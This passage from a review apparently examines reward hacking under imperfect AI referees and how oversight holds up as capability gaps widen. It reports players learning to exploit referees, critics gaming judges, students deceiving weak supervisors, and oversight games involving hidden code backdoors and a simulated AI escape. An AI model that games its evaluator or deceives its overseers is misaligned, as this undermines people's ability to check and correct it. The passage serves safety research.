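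In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make the stronger claim that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium" and can't be corrected like a bug. In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several kinds of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated kinds, so the result is worse than the same total effort could have achieved.

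This doesn't mean that training makes the agent worse, and the shortfall may be small. Suppose two kinds of quality matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. If the evaluation has half the influence on the agent's behaviour and the designer's real goal has the other half, the agent achieves 95% of the best possible quality. If the evaluation has 90% of the influence, the agent achieves 77%, and the proposition holds in both cases.

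Wang and Huang also argue that evaluations cover less and less as agents gain tools, because tools can go wrong in combination. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If some fixed share of pairs needs its own check, a developer's spending on evaluation must grow roughly with the square of the number of tools to keep the same coverage.

### Errors too large for a penalty to contain

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a player close to its starting behaviour, where they hope the referee's errors are small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

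Suppose the referee overrates one in every t³ of the player's starting answers by more than t points. The player then changes only how often it gives such answers, raising their share to 10/t. Its average reward rises by about 10 points or more, whatever t is, but the KL divergence from its starting behavior shrinks as t grows.

| Overrated by more than | How often the player gives such answers | KL divergence |
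|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

In the second row, the player behaves as before 99.999% of the time and incurs almost no penalty, yet its reward has gone up by 10 points. By using even larger errors, it could raise its reward without limit, while the true quality of its answers would stay about the same.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, loosening the penalty makes the true quality rise without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a gradual change between the two cases. Optimisation remains useful when true quality has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

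Most model referees can't have heavy-tailed errors, because they score on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 9. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested have no such limits but still appeared light-tailed. They also searched for inputs that one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, would greatly overrate. Using the best of these inputs in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the reward by less than 0.03 points.

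The three-answer example shows why a fixed scale isn't enough. All its scores lie between 0 and 1, but the referee gives its highest score to a kind of answer that is always wrong, so the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

An unbiased referee can fail for the same reason. Suppose the referee scores excellent and terrible answers exactly right, but its scores for mediocre ones are randomly too high or too low. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers that were scored too high by chance. Selecting harder for high scores will never raise the true quality above the mediocre range.

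### When a possible exploit becomes a real one

None of these theorems predicts whether a particular training run will find an exploit. In the formula behind the first table, an exploit's rarity offers little protection. If convincing wrong answers started out 10,000 times rarer, at one in a million instead of 1%, they would match the correct ones at k = 126 instead of 34, which is less than four times the pressure.

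In real training, the player learns only from the answers it samples. A run that scores 76,800 answers, as Lyu and colleagues' did, would have only about a 7% chance of containing one of those one-in-a-million answers. But training changes how likely the player is to give each answer, so an answer that is very rare at the start may become common enough to be rewarded later.

A referee can be exploited and still be useful, because the amount of harm varies. If the player can write a wrong answer that beats the correct one on only 5% of problems, even perfect exploitation can lower accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

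Some errors hardly matter at all. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training with a noisy checker and found that the outcome depends on one number:

J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If J is positive, wrong answers die out and the noise mainly slows learning down. If it is negative, they take over.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports an experiment with random errors in a reward based on unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program. The best average test score during training was 0.892 with 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, and 0.869 with 30% wrong in each direction. It fell to 0.781 when half the verdicts were wrong and so carried no information. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

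A player can learn to cause a referee's systematic errors, but not its random ones. If the scores in the three-answer example are chances of acceptance, the referee accepts 80% of correct answers and, at the start, about 31% of wrong ones, so J is 0.49. As convincing wrong answers replace plain ones, the share of wrong answers accepted climbs towards 90% and J becomes negative. So a positive J before training guarantees success only if the error rates stay the same.

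### Less optimisation, fewer outputs or smaller errors

One reply to the general argument is to stop optimising early. In the first table, stopping near k = 10 would give 90% accuracy, but the developer needs a way to know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a safe stopping point for a developer who can bound how far the referee's reward differs from the true one. This rule is cautious and may sacrifice real improvement, because if training continued past that point, only one of the possible true rewards would fall, while most of the others would keep rising.

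Exploitation also depends on the method of optimisation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that picking the highest-scoring of n answers leads to exploitation when n is large. It also gives a more pessimistic selection rule that accounts for the reward model's uncertainty. The rule's results provably don't get worse as n grows, so more computation doesn't have to mean more exploitation.

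A second approach is to restrict what the player can do. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, this reward is unhackable, because an extra point of reward always makes up for a dirty kitchen. If the robot may also choose at random whether to clean a room, the reward becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, then earns more reward than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), although it is worth less (0.5 against 1).

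They proved that, for any finite set of policies, there is an imperfect reward that is unhackable, is not constant, and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, which excludes sets of policies that differ only along a single line. The corrected theorem shows only that such a reward exists, and the developer's own referee may not provide one.

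A narrower guarantee may be enough in practice, because a developer mainly wants to know that the trained player won't be worse than the original. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable when the only policies compared are a reference policy and the one that scores best under that reward.

Restricting the format of answers is a much weaker safeguard. Kenton and colleagues made the player write its solutions as numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than with free-form answers and then fell quickly, possibly because following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

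The strongest guarantee comes from keeping every error small. If the referee's score is never more than ε away from the true value, the answer with the highest score can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the referee can overrate one answer by ε and underrate another by ε. If correct answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one as long as ε is below 0.5. Both results hold however capable the player is and however long it trains.

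But the limit has to cover every answer the player could write. In the three-answer example, the referee is off by 0.2 on plain correct answers, 0.3 on plain wrong ones and 0.9 on convincing wrong ones, so a test without convincing wrong answers would put ε at 0.3 instead of 0.9. Small errors can also add up over a long task. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* guarantees that planning with a flawed model of the environment is safe, to within a chosen tolerance, only up to a certain number of steps ahead.

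### A reward that changes

The last reply is to keep changing the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can work in their model if the designer keeps updating the reward to include whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it uses. In the recommendation example, that means rewarding revenue and engagement until all four amounts reach 5, and then stopping. The proof also requires that the agent not waste resources or change the world faster than the designer can respond. However, the designer needs to see all four amounts, which is like having gold labels throughout training.

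Debate changes the reward without gold labels. The referee stays frozen, but an answer's score now depends on what the critic says about it. Suppose the referee initially gives a convincing wrong answer 0.9 and a plain correct answer 0.8. If the critic finds the flaw in the wrong answer and lowers its score to 0.5, while its objections to the correct answer lower that score only to 0.7, the correct answer earns more. But if the critic uses the same rhetoric against both and lowers each score by 0.3, the wrong answer still wins by 0.6 to 0.5. To stop the wrong answer from winning, the critic has to lower its score by at least 0.1 more than the correct answer's.

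In their post, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to the process to prevent it. They present debate as one such safeguard.

None of the theorems above proves the hypothesis that every imperfect referee is exploited in the end. The main evidence for it is that a single player learned to exploit the referee in every set-up tested. One variant showed the referee two solutions and asked which was better. The player exploited this referee even faster than one that saw a single solution, because the referee's choices depended on things other than correctness.

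Other experiments give some evidence against the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues found no visible exploitation of small xVerify referees that were given the correct answer, and Zhou found none when the referee had to solve each problem first. Supporters of the hypothesis could reply that the optimisation in those experiments wasn't strong enough. That may be true, but they could say the same about any negative result unless they specify in advance how much optimisation would be enough.

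The theorems also apply when a critic is added. If the critic stopped learning, the player would face a fixed reward, and that reward would almost certainly be hackable. Debate relies on the critic learning to answer each new trick before the player has gained much from it. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve than updating the referee or constraining the optimisation, because the critic draws on the player's own abilities. But when there was no word limit, their critic exploited the referee too.

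## Is there a gap beyond which a referee fails?

Nobody has found a capability gap beyond which every referee fails. In most experiments, referees get worse gradually as the gap widens, and on some tasks the gap makes no clear difference. But even a gradual decline in judgement can make training fail suddenly, and no experiment so far has trained players on the verdicts of far weaker referees.

### Three different claims

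People who worry about large gaps may have any of three claims in mind, and each predicts something different as players improve.

- There is a sharp threshold. The referee does its job until the player is a certain distance ahead, and then it fails abruptly. Tests at smaller gaps would look reassuring and give no warning.
- Success declines smoothly. Every increase in the gap costs the referee some accuracy, so a developer could measure the decline over small gaps and predict what a larger one would do.
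- The gap matters little once you know how good the referee is. A developer would only need to measure how often the referee accepts right and wrong answers, and could ignore how capable the player is.

### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues tried to measure the decline directly in their games between an overseer and an opponent. In their formula, a model's task rating depends on its general Elo rating, g, with two plateaus joined by a straight line:

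task rating = E₁, if g is below g₁

task rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂

task rating = E₂, if g is above g₂

Between the plateaus, each extra point of general Elo adds α points to the task rating. The table shows the results for four games, and the predicted success rate when the opponent's general Elo is 400 points above the overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's job | As general Elo rises | Predicted success |
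|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Overseers improve, opponents don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | Both improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improve, opponents barely | 9.4% |

For comparison, the plain Elo formula gives 9.1% to a side rated 400 points below its opponent.

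Debate looks much the safest partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The figure for Wargames is probably low because the game favours the opponent at every level. The size of the gap probably has little to do with it, because opponents with more general ability were hardly any better at the game.

Engels and colleagues calculated these success rates from the results of single contests, rather than measuring them directly. The rates are for a chain of overseers with the best number of steps. Their strongest model was 274 general Elo points above their weakest, so a gap of 400 is outside the data. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents won no more than about half of their games against the weakest overseers. The prediction of 10.0% therefore depends on opponents continuing to improve beyond the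 best model tested.

### What the slopes and plateaus imply

If the overseer stays the same, each 100-point increase in its opponents' general Elo divides the overseer's odds of winning by 10^(α/4), where α is the opponents' slope.

| Opponents' slope | Odds divided by, per 100 points | Extra gap that takes success from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1,527 points |
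| 1 | 1.8 | 763 points |
| 2 | 3.2 | 382 points |

The decline is smooth. Even at a slope of 2, falling from 90% to 10% takes a wider gap than any between the models tested. At a slope of 0, only the referee's own skill matters.

A plateau changes the slope of the overseer's success curve but doesn't cause a sudden drop. Once opponents reach their upper plateau, the overseer's success stops falling, however large the gap in general capability becomes. An overseer on its lower plateau is already as bad at the game as it can be, so making it slightly more capable won't help.

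The model assumes straight lines, so it can't rule out a sudden failure beyond some gap. Engels and colleagues also assumed, for the predictions at 400 points, that neither side reaches an upper plateau. They confirmed the full shape, with both plateaus, only in their simple counting game.

### Other evidence on the gap

*An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) also found a gradual relationship. Models answered questions before and after reading a deceptive explanation from another model, across more than 10,000 question-answer pairs. The more capable a model was relative to its deceiver, the less often it abandoned a correct answer. The correlation was somewhat stronger than −0.45, which leaves a lot of scatter. It also doesn't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the model's own ability, because a more capable model has a larger advantage over any given deceiver.

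In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. But a 3-billion-parameter supervisor helped a 7-billion-parameter student (a size ratio of about 2.3) more than a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor helped a 3-billion-parameter student (a ratio of 2). The size ratio alone therefore can't explain the gains.

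Whether the gap matters may depend on the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model's disagreement with another's answer as a sign that the answer was wrong. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, the method's success had no clear relation to the capability gap (rank correlation 0.12), and the best pairs were models of the same size from different families. On TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, the method worked better when the checker was more capable than the answering model (0.63).

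A plausible reason is that a checker can't recognise a false date or name if it never learned the true one. On a multiple-choice question, a model with different training may catch the error without being any more capable. In Wang's crossed design, the referee's starting AUC tracked the depth of exploitation better than the gap did, which also favours the view that the referee's own quality matters most.

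### How a gradual decline can end suddenly

The clearest case for a sharp threshold concerns J, the share of correct answers the referee accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Rad and colleagues tested whether training fails once J drops below zero by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and adding artificial errors to the reward. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

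J doesn't directly include the player's capability, but the referee's error rates could change from one generation of players to the next, as they can during a single training run.

Suppose a referee always accepts 80% of correct answers, but the share of wrong answers it accepts rises by 10 percentage points with each new generation. Rad and colleagues' formula implies that, late in training, the time needed to make wrong answers rare is proportional to 1/J.

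| Player's generation | Wrong answers accepted | J | Training time, relative to the first generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.1 | 5 |
| 6 | 80% | 0 | The player never learns |
| 7 | 90% | −0.1 | Wrong answers take over |

All three claims hold in this example. The referee's judgement declines smoothly, its error rates alone decide the outcome, and the developer still sees training stop working between the fifth and sixth generations. The developer would have some warning, because training would slow down first.

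A sudden change in the player's strategy might give no such warning. Pan and colleagues saw true reward drop abruptly as they made some of their agents larger. They also increased the agents' power in other ways, such as letting an agent of fixed size control a car's acceleration more finely in a traffic simulation. The reward it was trained on stayed roughly the same while the true reward fell. They concluded that extending visible trends won't catch every case, because a more capable agent can switch to a different kind of behaviour.

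A developer who measured J on a weaker player's answers could miss such a change too. If the new strategy produces wrong answers of a kind the referee has never judged, the referee's old error rates are weak evidence of how often it will misjudge them.

### Errors that the referee can't see

Some people think any referee will fail if the capability gap is large enough. They argue that a referee can understand only so much, so a sufficiently capable player can write a wrong answer whose flaw the referee can't understand. A critic may point out the flaw, but the referee can't follow the explanation or tell a real objection from a bluff. The wrong answer then earns the reward, and training makes similar answers more common.

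This argument needs several premises, and the experiments don't support them equally well.

The idea of such a gap assumes that more capable players make errors that are harder to detect. Wang's referees did accept more wrong answers from the larger player, even before training. But in Backdoor Code, Engels and colleagues found that although more capable models more often produced a working program with a hidden flaw, those programs were no more likely to get past the overseer than similar ones from weaker models. Stronger models were better at programming without being better at hiding things, at least when following a prompt.

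The argument also assumes that pointing out an error doesn't help. This is true for some referees, since critics didn't help in two of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested. The researchers' reviews of the referees' written verdicts suggest why referees go wrong. In 89–100% of the cases where a referee accepted a wrong answer to an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, it had adopted the player's rule and repeated the player's worked examples without checking the rule on the grid that mattered. When referees rejected correct answers, they had usually built a plausible argument for the wrong verdict.

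Those referees failed to make a check or reasoned badly, which is different from being unable to understand the error. A more careful referee of the same ability might have caught many of the mistakes.

Whether a referee can understand an objection also depends on the kind of error. A critic can expose a broken program with one input on which it fails, however clever the programmer was. A subtle flaw in a twenty-year forecast is much harder to expose, even if the forecaster is mediocre. Obfuscated arguments are the extreme case, because even the critic can't find the flaw.

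*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) builds this limit into its rules. A critic's objection counts only if it comes with evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can check within a fixed budget. The critic can also object that the answer itself can't be checked within the budget, by pointing to a missing step or an undefined symbol.

A referee that rejected answers it couldn't follow would be harder to fool. But it would also reject correct answers that are too difficult for it, so a very capable player would learn to give only answers the referee can check. And the rule wouldn't catch an error in a step that looks complete.

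Finally, the argument assumes that training will favour undetectable errors. It will if they score higher than correct answers, or if the player can't find a correct answer. But if the referee always accepts both, training should favour whichever was more common at the start. Rad and colleagues show that when several correct answers earn the same reward, training under GRPO eventually settles on the one that was initially most common. The same mathematics should apply when the referee can't tell a wrong answer from a correct one, because the calculation uses the reward and not whether the answer is correct.

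If a player starts with 40% correct answers and 10% errors the referee can't detect, the correct answers should come to dominate, but if those shares are reversed, the errors should. So a more capable player may be safer on problems it can usually solve and more dangerous on those it can't. The general proofs about imperfect rewards don't show which case is more common.

### Has anybody tested a large gap?

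The largest gaps come from experiments in which nobody trained a player to win the referee's approval.

| Study | Largest gap tested | Player trained on the referee's verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | About ten million times as much pre-training compute | No, the student imitated labels |
| Elasky and colleagues | 50 percentage points in solve rate | No |
| Engels and colleagues | 274 points of general Elo | No |
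| Kenton and colleagues | 8 percentage points in solve rate, at the peak of debate training | Yes |
| Wang | Player 2.6 times the referee's size, with nearly equal solve rates | Yes |

Burns and colleagues studied by far the widest gap, but they warn that the mistakes weak models make today may differ from the ones people will make when supervising superhuman models.

Kenton and colleagues give a similar warning about their own experiment, in which the player and referee had similar architectures and training data. The failures could differ in kind when people oversee a superhuman system, or when a trusted weak model oversees a much stronger untrusted one.

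A large gap is also hard to study fairly. The strongest available players can exceed a competent referee by only a limited amount, so the easiest way to widen the gap is to use a very weak referee. If training then fails, the cause may be the referee's weakness rather than the gap.

### Letting each generation judge the next

Perhaps nobody needs a referee that can cope with a very large gap. If developers use each generation of models to judge the next, as Kenton and colleagues suggest they may, every referee will be only slightly behind its player. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier version of this idea, recursive reward modelling (Leike and colleagues, 2018), in which successively more capable reward models help to train increasingly powerful systems.

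Engels and colleagues call the general approach nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so if the steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain works is the product of each step's chance of success.

As an illustration with made-up ratings, suppose the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose also that each point of general Elo adds one point to either side's rating in the game (a slope of 1), and that the final opponent's general Elo is 400 points above the first overseer's.

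In a single step, the 400-point gap cancels the overseer's advantage, so the overseer wins 50% of the time. With two steps of 200, each overseer keeps a net advantage of 200 points and wins 76% of the time. Both have to win, so the chain succeeds 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time. With four steps of 100, each overseer wins 85% of the time, but the chain succeeds only 52% of the time because all four have to win.

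The result depends heavily on the advantage the overseer starts with.

| Overseer's advantage at equal ability | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Intermediate steps therefore help only up to a point, and without an advantage they make things worse. This agrees with the paper's own analysis. When the overseer's advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps approaches:

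gap × ln 10 / 400

For a gap of 400, that is about 2.3. With an advantage of only 400, the paper's exact condition gives a value very close to 2. Engels and colleagues also proved that a single step is best when neither side has an advantage at equal ability.

The best number of steps also depends on whether overseers or opponents gain more from general ability. In the games where overseers gained more, the best number increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code, where opponents gained more, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, opponents were so far ahead that one step was best again.

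### Do errors build up across generations?

The chance of failure still builds up when the steps are small. In the illustration with a 400-point advantage, steps of about 200 points are best whatever the total gap. The table compares them with a single step.

| Total gap | One step | Steps of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 58% |
| 800 | 9.1% | 33% |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 3,200 | Almost 0% | 1.2% |

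The chain does far better than a single overseer, but each doubling of the gap squares its chance of success. There is no threshold here, only a steady loss at every generation. Engels and colleagues describe the loss over repeated rounds of oversight as a half-life, the time until there is an even chance that oversight has failed:

half-life = time per round × ln 0.5 / ln(1 − chance of failure per round)

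If each generation counts as one round with a 5% chance of failure, the half-life is about 14 generations. With a 1% chance, it is about 69.

These calculations treat failures as independent and permanent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make the errors either compound or shrink. If the same weakness caused every failure in the four-step chain, all four steps would fail together, and the chain would succeed 85% of the time instead of 52%. But if the first referee overrates long answers, the next model learns to write them and may overrate them even more when it becomes the referee. The chance of failure would then grow from one generation to the next.

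Chains of models have had mixed results, and in the experiments by Burns and colleagues they clearly helped only in chess. There, students trained directly by a weak supervisor stopped improving as they got larger, while students at the end of a chain with two intermediate models kept improving. Burns and colleagues think chess was the exception because it was the only setting where students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap as the gap widened, which is the problem that smaller steps solve.

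*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) reports that students deceived their weak supervisors more as the capability gap grew, and that adding an intermediate model reduced this somewhat. It suggests that the intermediate model's knowledge covered some cases that the weakest model's didn't, which left the final student fewer chances to deceive.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found less protection. A weak model taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then taught GPT-4o mini. The extra step preserved some of the final model's accuracy, but the chain still passed on too much of the weak model's corruption. In all three studies, each model learned from the previous model's answers or labels. None trained a player on a referee's verdicts and then used that player as the next referee.
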